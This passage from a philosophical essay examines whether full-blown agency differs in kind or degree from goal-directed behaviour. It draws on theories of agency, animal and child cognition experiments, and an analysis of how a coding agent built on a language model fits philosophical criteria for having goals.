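Hilary Kornblith made a similar regress argument in *On Reflection* (2012). Philosophers often turn to reflection because they distrust our unreflective beliefs and desires, or doubt that these are fully our own. But the beliefs and desires we form through reflection can also be mistaken or not fully our own, so if the unreflective ones need checking, these do too. Watson had already raised much the same objection to Frankfurt's second-order desires.

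A critic might deny that deliberating is something we do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency explains, we can't normally intend to think a particular thought before we think it, and Galen Strawson concluded that thoughts are hardly ever actions. Decisions raise the same difficulty, because someone who already intends to decide to resign seems to have decided. Alfred Mele answered that people who deliberate usually intend to settle a question, and they can intend this without yet knowing the answer. The woman can therefore set about making up her mind on purpose, which is almost all the regress argument requires.

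People who believe in a threshold can hardly accept the critic's suggestion that deliberation just happens to us, since they think we are most active when we deliberate. They could instead say that deliberation is by nature an action and needs nothing earlier to make it one. Some philosophers say this about acts of will, in reply to Gilbert Ryle's objection that each act of will would need another before it. This stops the regress, but only by allowing at least one kind of action that does not depend on earlier reflection.

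### The capacity to reflect

A better reply open to Korsgaard is that the threshold requires only the capacity to reflect. Habit, skill and Huck's lie are then no longer counterexamples. This reply also blocks the regress as Arpaly and Schroeder stated it. The woman could have asked whether her mortgage was worth thinking about, and perhaps whether that question was worth asking, but she did not have to ask either.

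The regress still leaves a difficulty. When the woman turns to her mortgage without reflecting on whether to, something other than an act of reflection must make this a response to a reason and not a random change of subject. Presumably she noticed that the mortgage mattered to her decision, and this guided her next thought. An ape that fetches a stick because the fruit is out of reach might be guided in a similar way. If so, it is unclear why only the woman should count as acting. An unlicensed driver who takes a bend in the same way as a licensed one is also driving, though the licence may matter a great deal if there is an accident.

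Unused capacities do sometimes make a difference to what someone is doing. Frankfurt's driver guides his coasting car without touching the wheel, because he is ready to intervene. Perhaps people guide their habits in the same way, by being ready to reflect when something goes wrong, as Ding does when he reaches a difficult joint. But Ding has to notice that the joint is difficult before he can slow down. If he could notice this only by reflecting, he would first have to notice that it was time to reflect, and the regress would start again. So even this guidance depends on a sensitivity to the situation that does not come from reflection. The pianist relies on that sensitivity still more, since her skill makes most of her corrections before she could think about them.

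Boyle gives the capacity a larger role, holding that reason transforms the rest of an animal's mind. If so, the woman's thought and the ape's reaching are guided in different ways even when neither is reflecting, and the comparison with the two drivers is misleading. Steward finds this view convincing and traces it to Aristotle, who held that reason changes an animal's life much as being an animal changes the kind of life found in plants. But an oak really does grow and take in nourishment, though not in the way a cow does. By the same analogy, even if all human action were of a special kind, the cow crossing the field would still be acting.

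## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

Even if the cow crossing the field is acting, a woman crossing it may be acting in a way that differs in kind. People who see a sharp difference between full-blown agency and other purposive behaviour can mean at least three things. A common reply is that the difference can only be one of degree, because human abilities grew out of animal ones by small steps, but gradual change is evidence against only one of the three.

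### What "sharp" could mean

Someone who calls the difference one of kind might mean that there are no borderline cases. Every whole number is definitely odd or definitely even, whereas some teenagers are neither clearly children nor clearly adults.

A line can also be sharp because behaviour beyond it needs a new kind of explanation. Suppose some children kick a ball around all summer and gradually settle on teams, goals and an offside rule. Nobody can say which afternoon they started playing football. But by September, explaining why a goal did not count requires mentioning the offside rule, which did not exist in June. Korsgaard's distinction between a dog and a person is of this kind, because explaining what a person did can require mentioning what she thought justified it.

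The capacities that distinguish full-blown agency from mere goal-directed behaviour may depend on one another so closely that a being has either all of them or none. Davidson thought this was true of beliefs, desires and intentions.

Since animals closely resemble their parents, and children take years to learn self-control, we should expect borderline cases of full-blown agency. But gradual change does not guarantee them. If engineers connect a group of islands by building one bridge at a time, a single bridge will make it possible to drive from any island to any other. Small changes in a brain, or in an artificial neural network during training, might likewise produce an ability all at once.

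Gradual change does not count against a new kind of explanation, as the football example shows, or against interdependence. Builders lay the stones of an arch one at a time on a wooden frame, which they later remove. Adults may support a child in a similar way when they ask her why she hit her brother, before she can ask herself. Interdependent capacities might also grow together, as the four musicians' playing did when they became a quartet.

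### Agency by dimensions

Several recent writers have stopped looking for a single line. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agents along five dimensions, most of which have a minimal and a more demanding level:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks out or maintains certain states in many different situations. At the higher level, it chooses actions by working out what they would lead to and how valuable that would be, and does not merely repeat what has paid off before.
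- Autonomy: it can start its own behaviour, and at the higher level it relies more on what it has learned than on what was built in.
- Efficacy: it can affect the world without someone else having to act on its output.
- Planning: it can make decisions that depend on one another over a long period, using a learned sense of which outcomes are useful as means.
- Intentionality: it can act for reasons.

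Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Dung credits a system with a goal if doing so helps us to predict, explain or control its behaviour. A chess program meets this condition, but a pocket calculator does not, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. Dung treats goal-directedness as the basis of the other four dimensions, so a robot that moves entirely at random is not an agent, even though it starts its own movements and knocks things over. A system can score highly on some of these four dimensions and poorly on others. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, may score highly on all of them except efficacy.

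On this account, one system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we can compare their profiles but cannot rank them overall. The account has an advantage over theories on which only humans are agents, since those theories cannot describe how a rat's agency differs from a bacterium's.

However, the fifth dimension raises the older dispute again. Dung thinks that a being acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and then endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether a simpler being could also act for reasons. Korsgaard could accept all five dimensions and say that full-blown agency begins somewhere along the fifth. Describing agency by dimensions does not show that it varies smoothly, because there could be a sharp change along one of them.

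The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, updated July 2026) uses seven dimensions, which fit together more closely than Dung's. A system represents its surroundings and its possible actions, has goals, and can combine the two to form expectations about which behaviour would be most valuable. It bases its decisions on these expectations. It also plans and monitors longer sequences of actions, and learns when the results are not what it expected. The seventh dimension, autonomy, is how far it does all this without outside control.

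Chai and Railton call a system's position on these dimensions its agential profile, and suggest that clusters of similar profiles might correspond to different types of agent. They also call the seven capacities a "functional kind", because together they enable a system to pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. This is a form of interdependence, but it is already present in organisms much simpler than human beings. The larva of a sponge has only a precursor of a nervous system, yet it can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a limited sort of agent, unlike a grain of sand that the current carries along a similar path. They mention self-reflection only among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents, along with memory for particular episodes and self-regulation in light of norms.

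### Several lines instead of one

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that our ancestors passed through four stages of agency, each adding a way of supervising the processes below it. He uses living animals as stand-ins for these stages. Lizards represent goal-directed agents, which can pursue a goal flexibly and decide whether to act or hold back. Squirrels represent intentional agents, which can compare possible actions before choosing one. Great apes are rational agents, which can also monitor their own decision-making and partly understand why things happen. Humans are socially normative agents, who form goals together and hold themselves to shared standards.

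This view involves several important changes, and reflective self-control is part of more than one. An ape might monitor how it is deciding without judging its motives by standards it shares with others. Each new level of supervision could be a difference in kind even if it covered very little at first.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, defend a single threshold but place it much lower than Korsgaard would. They define agents as systems that things can be "up to", in Steward's phrase. What is up to an agent depends on its abilities, its environment and what it has learned and achieved as an individual, and its actions change all three. Agents also form new goals while pursuing the ones they started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open whatever it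 finds. Cats are above this threshold, but single-celled organisms are below it because their reactions to something like light seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on their individual histories.

John Symons and Syed Abumusab thought that dimensions and degrees were more useful than thresholds for the ethics of AI. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that there is a "categorical difference" between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent, since we rely on machines but trust agents, and we keep fail-safes in place for systems that are merely agent-like. This is a weak argument for a difference in the systems themselves. We can make a yes-or-no decision about something that varies continuously, as when we decide whether someone's eyesight is good enough to drive. We also use fail-safes with agents, as when banks require two signatures from people whose agency nobody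 doubts.

In 2024 they concluded that the leading language models were not yet agents, because people equipped them for particular tasks and the models had no individual course of development that shaped their goals. They made a partial exception for characters in a simulated town, which they thought could count as agents within the simulation. Each character was controlled by a language model that kept a record of the character's experiences and used it to plan. Their conclusion should be reconsidered because, according to Chai and Railton, most modern AI agents have components for memory and continual adaptation. Having these components does not settle whether the systems form new goals of their own.

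### Building an agent in small steps

Bratman approaches the problem by imagining a series of increasingly complex creatures. *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman 2017) traces this method to Paul Grice, who in 1974 proposed constructing "a sequence of types of creatures" in imagination (quoted in the notes *Creature construction approach to philosophical psychology, after Grice (1974)*). At each stage we ask which psychological concepts we need, and we revise the design when it fails to match the real creatures it is supposed to model.

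Bratman's "Valuing and the Will" (2000) starts with a creature that acts on whichever desire is strongest, given its beliefs. Bratman then lets it consider what it wants more carefully before acting. Because it has limited time to think, and what it does today may interfere with what it wants to do tomorrow, he lets it make plans, then adopt policies, and eventually adopt policies about its own desires. It now governs itself in Bratman's sense, although no single addition seemed to create a self. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* notes that "not all goal-directed agents are planning agents", so real creatures may stop at different points in the series.

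The series shows how small steps could lead to full-blown agency, but a small step can still be a difference in kind. Only a creature that has policies about its desires, like the last one in the series, can break such a policy. We may need to mention that it has done so to explain why it is annoyed with itself.

The series may also fail to reach its target. Margaret Gilbert raises a doubt of this kind about shared action in *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*. She imagines a customer who wants creatures that will carry a table together. Bratman's creatures each intend to do their part as long as the others do, so any of them may change its mind and walk off. Gilbert thinks the customer should order creatures that can make joint commitments, which none of them can cancel alone. A follower of Korsgaard could similarly say that a creature may have policies about its desires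 without ever asking whether they are justified. Bratman could add a step where the creature asks this, but that step would then matter more than the others.

The series also may not have to end in one place. Millgram (2013) points out in *Segmented Agency* that Bratman offers a model of self-government and allows that other psychological structures might achieve it too. Millgram thinks that people often specialise in one way of life after another and learn new standards each time. If so, they may govern themselves well without the lifelong policies that Bratman puts near the top of the series.

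### Five profiles compared

To see what evidence of a real gap would look like, we can score five cases from 0 (absent) to 3 (highly developed) on Chai and Railton's seven dimensions and on reflective self-control, labelled "reflection" in the table. The scores below are illustrative guesses.

| | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner | Rat | Adult human | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
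| Goal-directedness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Expectation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Decision-making | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning and self-monitoring | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Learning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Reflection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | ? |

The larva gets 3 for autonomy because nobody steers it, although it has few abilities to use independently. The vacuum cleaner is the one Chai and Railton describe. It learns a map of the room by wandering and starts up from time to time to check for dust. The coding agent plans a repair and checks its progress, but a user gives it the task. It also learns from failed tests while it works, though the underlying model usually stays the same afterwards.

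Its score for reflection is a question mark because it can criticise its own plan in writing, and people disagree about whether this involves assessing a motive. The rat's 0 is also open to dispute, since someone who thinks that noticing one's own uncertainty is a simple form of reflection might give it a 1.

By Dung's rule, the human is more of an agent than the rat, but there is no overall ranking of the rat and the coding agent, because the rat is more autonomous and the coding agent is better at planning.

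The jump from 0 to 3 in the last row is very weak evidence of a gap. The table leaves out chimpanzees and four-year-olds, who might fall in between. Many of our closest relatives are extinct, so even a table of every living species could show a gap that was not there a million years ago. The scores also only rank the cases. If we scored the human 1 instead of 3 for reflection, the ranking would be the same but the gap would look much smaller.

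Better evidence would come from scoring many more beings, including children of different ages, several species of ape and a wide range of AI systems. If they fell into two groups, and growing children passed quickly from one to the other, this would suggest that intermediate combinations are unstable and not just missing from the sample. Evidence that the other scores depend on reflection would be more telling. For example, if people who lost the ability to reflect after a brain injury also lost forms of planning and learning that unreflective animals never have, that would support interdependence. We would need new explanations if we could predict what beings in one group did only by asking what they thought was justified.

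Suppose instead that reflection increased evenly across the sample, or that it varied independently of everything else. In the second case, some beings would plan brilliantly without assessing their motives, while others would assess their motives but have little power to act on the result, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. In either case, any line we drew between goal-directed behaviour and full-blown agency would resemble the age of majority. There are good reasons to set that age at eighteen rather than eight, but nobody could discover that adulthood truly begins at eighteen. A court and a software company might also have good reasons to draw the line for agency in different places.

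A profile can also hide differences between the things it compares. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argued that ChatGPT was a "library-that-talks" rather than a weak agent. They described it as a linguistic automaton that could take part in purposeful tasks without having purposes itself. If they are right, a low score for goal-directedness would be misleading, because it suggests that ChatGPT has a little of something it lacks entirely.

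### The reply from difference in kind

Defenders of a difference in kind can make a similar objection to the human column. If reason transforms a person's perceptions and desires, as Boyle holds, the human's 3 for goal-directedness does not measure more of what the rat has. If we scored a parrot and a newsreader on how clearly they speak, the parrot might do quite well, but the scores would not show that only the newsreader is telling us the news.

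Someone who thinks the difference is one of degree can answer that the same tests often work on both people and rats, such as testing whether they will keep working for a food they no longer want. If one theory of goals and expectations predicts the results in both species, they probably have some capacity in common. But people may share this capacity with rats and still use it in a way that needs further explanation.

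The dispute is then about whether explaining an action by what the agent thought justified it adds anything to a detailed account of her goals, expectations and self-monitoring. A rat that finds no food at the end of a passage corrects its expectation. The woman who is thinking of leaving her job may be persuaded by a friend's argument, which could also be called learning from feedback, but the argument might convince her that the promotion she has been working towards is not worth having. Rats' goals also change, with hunger or experience, but probably not because the rats have concluded that their old goals were mistaken. This seems the best case for a difference in kind. It relies on a change in the kind of explanation and is compatible with any number of borderline cases.

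### Whether agency is a natural kind

Perhaps there is no fact about where agency, or full-blown agency, begins. A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided up and not just what we care about. Gold is a standard example, whereas weeds are just plants that grow where gardeners don't want them. If being an agent is more like being a weed, then once we know how a system represents things, plans, learns and monitors itself, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is really an agent. Derek Parfit took a similar view of personal identity, which he thought consisted in facts about things like memory and intention.

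The difference could be one of kind even if there are borderline cases, since some natural kinds may have vague boundaries. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a kind can be a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together, as inheritance and interbreeding do for the traits of a species. Chai and Railton's seven capacities might form such a cluster. For example, learning is more useful to a system that can act on what it has learned, so natural selection may favour having both capacities, and engineers have reason to combine them.

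Full-blown agency is a less convincing candidate. Wanting a particular desire to prevail, making sense of oneself, following policies and asking for justifications can occur separately, as they seemed to when the woman at the party knowingly smoked. A review of Bratman's essays, *Structures of Agency*, suggests that several different structures may do the jobs that Bratman gives to one. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, adds that recent theories mostly describe an ideal agent and explain real agents by comparison with it. If there are several ideals, someone can be close to one and far from another, so there is no single answer to how near she is to full-blown agency.

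Dung intends the dimensions to be useful whether or not they capture the real nature of agency. The difference-in-kind claim could also be true even if agency is not a natural kind. Jade is not a natural kind because the word covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Agency" might likewise cover two different things, what rats do and what people do.

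## Experiments on animals and young children

A rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food or purely out of habit. As long as the rat still likes the food, its behaviour fits both explanations. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished between the two by putting rats off the food they had worked for.

### Spoiling the reward

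Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then used illness to make some rats dislike the earned pellets and others dislike the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those that disliked the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing now brought something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are no longer worth having. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes such behaviour as combining belief-like representations of what is probable with desire-like representations of what is valuable. The experiment therefore tests Davidson's condition that a desire and a belief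 cause the action, and the rats seem to have at least a rough version of both.

In 1996, Dickinson and other colleagues gave rats a pole that they could push left for one food and right for another. When the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in that direction. Since the pole was the same for both foods, this result makes it unlikely that the illness in the lever experiment had also put the rats off the lever because the lever reminded them of the pellets.

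Rats do not always pass the devaluation test: Adams reported in 1982 that they still pressed for devalued pellets after 500 rewarded presses in training, but not after 100. The usual explanation is that long training turns the press into a habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* warns against assuming that habits are always automatic or unintentional, and defines them by what the behaviour varies with. If Tom drinks a beer after work to get drunk, he will accept another drink that has the same effect, but if he drinks it out of habit, the time and place matter more. So there may be no single answer to whether a rat presses because it wants the food, even for the same rat and lever.

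Habits have proved harder to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, unlike people who had trained for one day. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to create habits by long training, and a later study in several laboratories found no overall effect of extra training. Robert Hardwick and colleagues had more success in 2019 by rushing people. Their participants practised pressing a certain key for each of several symbols and then learned new pairings. They pressed the right key when they had time, but often pressed the old one when they had only a fraction of a second. People may therefore form habits quite readily and be good at overriding them. If so, someone who stops pressing for a snack she no longer wants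 can act on her present desires, but she may still have the habit.

Rats are useful subjects partly because they cannot have read about experiments. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that rats that stop trying to escape from shocks cannot be reproducing a description of how such rats behave. A language model might be reproducing a description, which matters when researchers give devaluation tests to machines.

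### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this sort of experiment into a general standard, which they restated in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). We should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that a belief about what the action achieves and a desire for that outcome combine rationally to produce it. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarises this standard as two criteria. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence of "some sort of wanting". These criteria are looser than the original standard, which also requires the behaviour to change in a way that makes sense when an experimenter changes what the animal believes or wants.

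Devaluation tests the role of the rat's desire for food. An experimenter can test the role of its belief that pressing produces food by breaking that link, for example by delivering pellets just as often when the rat does nothing. Rats then press less.

In a harsher test, the response prevents the reward. Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a corridor where a food bowl moved away when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. They did not adjust their running to its effect, even though chicks running to a bowl look at least as purposeful as rats pressing a lever.

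Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal. When each peck at the signal began to cancel the food, the bird eventually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, so the bird went back to pecking, and it went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the bird had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it made the bird start pecking again.

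Heyes and Dickinson accept that an animal can fail their tests and still have beliefs and desires. If rats learn to work for sugar solution while hungry and are then made thirsty instead, they adjust how hard they work only if they have drunk the solution while thirsty before. Apparently they have to taste it while thirsty to find out that they want it then. An experimenter who did not know this would wrongly conclude that their behaviour had nothing to do with desire.

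Passing the tests is also limited evidence of agency. A short computer program could store which lever produces which food and how much each food is worth, and press a lever less when its food lost value. Whether the program would then have beliefs and desires depends on how rich their content has to be. Either way, the criteria fit the weak reading of "intentional", since a rat can pass without ever considering whether the food is worth wanting.

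### Preparing for later

In Bratman's planning theory, an intention formed now settles what the agent will do later. The animal studies closest to this idea test whether animals prepare for needs they do not have yet.

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues tested western scrub jays, which store food. The birds spent some mornings in a room with breakfast and others in a room without. One evening they unexpectedly got pine nuts that they could hide in either room, and they hid about three times as many in the room where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment each room offered a different breakfast, and the jays tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked. Fewer than ten birds took part in each experiment.

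The jays may have stored nuts in the first room because they associated it with hunger, though this explains the second experiment less well. Their foresight may also be limited to hiding food, which jays have evolved to do. In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley allows that reasons for action can be bound to a context in this way.

Ravens do not normally use tools, so their success in a test with tools is harder to explain as an adaptation for one task. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone. Later, with no box in sight, the ravens could choose one object from a tray. They usually took the stone and used it when the box came back, which in one test was 17 hours later. They did about as well with a token they could exchange for food.

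But the ravens had already used the stone to get food. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated a learner that only attaches value to objects that have led to food, without representing any future event, and it also chose the useful object. The ravens may have represented a future event, but their choices do not show that they did.

In a field study published in 2014, Karline Janmaat and colleagues followed five wild female chimpanzees in a West African forest for 275 days. The females left their nests earlier, often before sunrise, when they were going to breakfast on short-lived fruits such as figs. They left earlier still if the fruit was far away, and they tended to build the previous night's nest in its direction.

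Kaufmann thinks that chimpanzees meet Bratman's conditions for planning, and argues that they form intentions about the future without language. The nests suggest that a chimpanzee can take early steps towards a later goal. It is less clear that she has settled on the figs in the way that the woman who decides on Monday to resign on Friday has settled on resigning. A chimpanzee who reconsidered her options every few minutes, and kept finding that figs were best, would build her nest in the same place. Someone could test whether she has settled on the figs by offering her something slightly better on the way and seeing whether she reconsiders.

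### Resisting temptation

Reflective self-control requires an agent to hold back from acting on an impulse, which even cuttlefish can do. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues let six cuttlefish either eat prawn at once or wait for live shrimp, which they preferred. The cuttlefish could wait between 50 and 130 seconds. When they could see the shrimp but would never get it, they ate the prawn, so they were not just slow to respond to food. However, a cuttlefish can wait for the shrimp without having any view about its desire for the prawn.

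Pigeons can seem to protect themselves from temptation, like an addict who gives his money to a friend, which looks much more reflective. Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported in 1972 that pigeons offered two seconds of access to grain immediately, or four seconds after a four-second delay, always took the smaller reward. But when the birds could peck a key beforehand that removed the smaller reward from the later choice, they did so if that choice was far enough ahead.

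A simple formula explains this without any desire about a desire. Suppose that the value of a reward of size A after a delay of D seconds is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how steeply delay reduces value. Let k be 1. When the pigeon can eat at once, the small reward is worth 2/1 = 2, and the large one is worth 4/5 = 0.8, so it takes the small one. Ten seconds earlier, the small reward is worth 2/11, or about 0.18, and the large one 4/15, or about 0.27. The pigeon therefore prefers the large reward at that point and pecks the key that leads to it. It acts on its strongest preference both times, and never has to anticipate that its preference will change.

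Theodore Evans and Michael Beran came closer to showing that an animal manages its own impulses. In 2007 they tested four chimpanzees with sweets that kept piling up until the animal took one. The chimpanzees waited longer if they had toys. They also played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach than when they could see the sweets but not reach them, as if they were distracting themselves. Boredom doesn't easily explain this, because it should have been similar in both cases. But perhaps having sweets within reach excited the chimpanzees, and they played to work off the excitement. Even if they played in order to resist the sweets, they had an ordinary reason to resist, because waiting earned them more sweets.

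### Monitoring one's own memory

Korsgaard's argument begins with awareness of one's own mental states, and Robert Hampton tested for a simple form of this awareness in 2001. He showed a rhesus monkey a picture and, after a delay, usually let it choose whether to take a memory test. On about a third of trials, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test earned a less attractive pellet.

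Both of Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they could not avoid. They also declined the test more often when he had not shown them a picture. They had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the pictures looked. Something about the state of their memory must have guided them.

A monkey might have learned to decline whenever it had a certain feeling, just as it might learn to drink when its mouth is dry, without having any thought about memory. Peter Carruthers and David Williams take a similar view of the evidence from apes. They think apes monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort. Tomasello replies in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that apes can sometimes work out that they are uncertain because they lack a piece of information, and then go and get it. For example, apes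 that have not seen where the food went will look inside two containers before choosing one. Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018) tested this sort of search in *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, using a device with five hiding places but only three chimpanzees.

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, Jones and Call (2024) address Davidson's claim that a believer must understand that it could be mistaken. Chimpanzees chose one of two cups and could then swap their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They swapped more often when they had not seen the experimenter hide the food. Jones and Call conclude that the chimpanzees realised they might be wrong. The chimpanzees may instead have judged that the food was equally likely to be in either cup, which is a judgement about the cups rather than their own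 beliefs. In either case, they distinguished a guess from a certainty without language, which is hard to explain on Davidson's argument.

None of this amounts to evaluating a motive. Hampton's monkeys used the state of their memory to get the best reward they could, much as a driver uses a fuel gauge to decide whether to stop for petrol. Nothing suggests that the monkeys considered whether to want peanuts.

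### Losing the grounds for a belief

In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published a study in *Science* that comes close to testing whether chimpanzees can question their grounds for a belief, as rational beings do on Korsgaard's account. Chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda chose between boxes that might contain food.

In the first two experiments, the chimpanzees got a clue pointing to one box, chose a box, and then got a clue pointing to the other box. Some clues were weak, such as crumbs near a box, and others were strong, such as something rattling inside. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the weak clue came first. Engelmann told Krywko (2025), in *The evolution of rationality*, that many other animals would probably pass this test.

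The later experiments were harder. In the third experiment, the chimpanzees saw food in one box, heard a rattle from another and learned nothing about the remaining box. When the experimenters took away the box with the visible food, the animals chose the one that had rattled. In the fourth, hearing the same rattle again did not make them more likely to choose that box, so they were not just adding up clues.

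In the fifth experiment, the experimenter undermined a clue. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took a stone out of it. In the visual version, the chimpanzee had seen what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed that it was a picture of an apple. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), an abstract for a talk about this research, describes the controls. In one, the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have made the noise. The chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the stone or the picture than in the controls, and the effect was about the same for sounds and sights. They were therefore not just avoiding any box that turned out to contain something inedible.

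The samples were small, and reports of their size differ. Krywko writes that 20 chimpanzees took part in all five experiments, that they followed the evidence in about 80 per cent of cases, and that about 18 of them showed the expected pattern. The abstract lists 15 animals for the first two experiments and 22 for the stone experiment. The difference does not affect the main result.

It is harder to say what the chimpanzees were thinking. Perhaps a chimpanzee realised that its reason for believing there was food in the box was no longer good. But it might have thought only about the box, and concluded that the stone had made the noise. Similarly, a woman who hears a doorbell and then realises that it came from the television will stay in her chair, without having to think about why she believed someone was at the door. The second explanation does not involve reflection, but it still credits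 the chimpanzee with a good understanding of causes, so it is not as simple as Lind's explanation of the ravens.

In Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do*, Engelmann said the behaviour is "very hard to explain" without some notion of reflection. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the research, agreed, but said it is unclear how animals without language could represent what people put into sentences. He added that they may think in pictures. Schleihauf suggested that people are distinctive in giving each other reasons and asking for them.

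The study weakens the claim that only humans assess their reasons, at least where those are reasons for belief. Defending the claim now requires saying what assessing a reason involves beyond dropping a belief when its support fails. One answer is that the animal must go back and check its grounds itself. O'Madagain and colleagues (2022) tested whether apes and children do this in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*. The participants chose the box that seemed to hold the larger reward, then saw both boxes from another side, through lenses that could make the rewards look bigger or smaller. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that when the second view conflicted with their choice, apes and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not. This is closer to checking one's grounds, though an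 animal might look again just because the conflicting views had made it uncertain.

A second experiment supports Schleihauf's suggestion. When a partner who could see the contents pointed to the other box, children of both ages tended to check again, but chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. Chimpanzees do not always ignore what others know, however. In a further experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, they changed their choice more often when only a competitor had evidence than when only they did. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and paying attention to who is better informed is very different from asking them for a reason.

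### How children come to evaluate motives

Children begin with simpler abilities. In 2008 Ulrike Klossek and colleagues gave a devaluation test to children aged one to four, who touched pictures on a screen to see cartoons. After seeing one cartoon too often, the older children touched its picture less, but those under about two did not. A later study suggested that the result depends partly on how the children are trained, so age two is not a firm boundary.

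Three-year-olds have the same trouble as Hurley's chimpanzee Sheba, who kept pointing to the larger dish of sweets. Stephanie Carlson and colleagues gave preschool children a similar task in 2005. Four-year-olds did better than three-year-olds, and three-year-olds did better when symbols replaced the sweets, just as numerals had helped Sheba. So although three-year-olds can already talk, whether they can act on what they know may depend on whether the temptation is in view.

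A little later, children learn to manage temptation deliberately. In 1983 Harriet and Walter Mischel asked children what would make it easier to wait for a better treat. By about five, children tended to know that covering the treat helps, while younger children often preferred to leave it in view. A five-year-old who covers a marshmallow wants not to act on her desire to eat it, which is close to one of Frankfurt's second-order volitions. But she may object to the desire only because acting on it would mean missing out on a second marshmallow, which Taylor would call weak evaluation.

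Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom found something closer to strong evaluation in 2016. They told children and adults about two characters who both did the right thing, one of whom first had to overcome a desire to do wrong. Children aged three to eight thought the character without the bad desire was morally better, while adults preferred the one who had struggled. The characters behaved equally well, so the children must have been judging the desire itself. But the desire was someone else's, and a child can disapprove of a motive in a story before she notices it in herself or can do anything about it.

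Their method depends on language, so it would be hard to adapt for apes. A version without words would need an animal to work against one of its own desires even though it could give in and still get everything else it wanted.

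## Philosophical criteria applied to AI systems

A language model can discuss its motives at length whether or not it has any, whereas an ape may have motives that it cannot describe. Philosophers disagree about what would show that a language model has motives, and their criteria lead to conflicting conclusions even about a single system, such as a coding agent that keeps revising a program until the tests pass.

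The coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program. The model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. If the text contains a command, such as one to run the tests, the program runs it and adds the result to the text. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the brain, which mainly controls a body and can predict as a by-product of that control. Developers instead train a model to predict text first and then equip it to control things.

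### Explaining what it does by its goals

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, we would work out the coding agent's next move from the currents in its chips. From the design stance, we would ask how its developers meant it to work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them. If we assume that it wants the tests to pass and believes the fault is in the file that handles dates, we can predict that it will probably open that file next. In practice, this is often the only way we can predict what it will do. Dennett held that anything we can predict usefully and extensively in this way is by definition an intentional system, so on his account the coding agent almost certainly has beliefs and desires.

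In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks that defining agency by the success of the intentional stance makes it depend too much on the observer. He treats that success as evidence that a system is an agent, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, though the ability to drive does not consist in having one.

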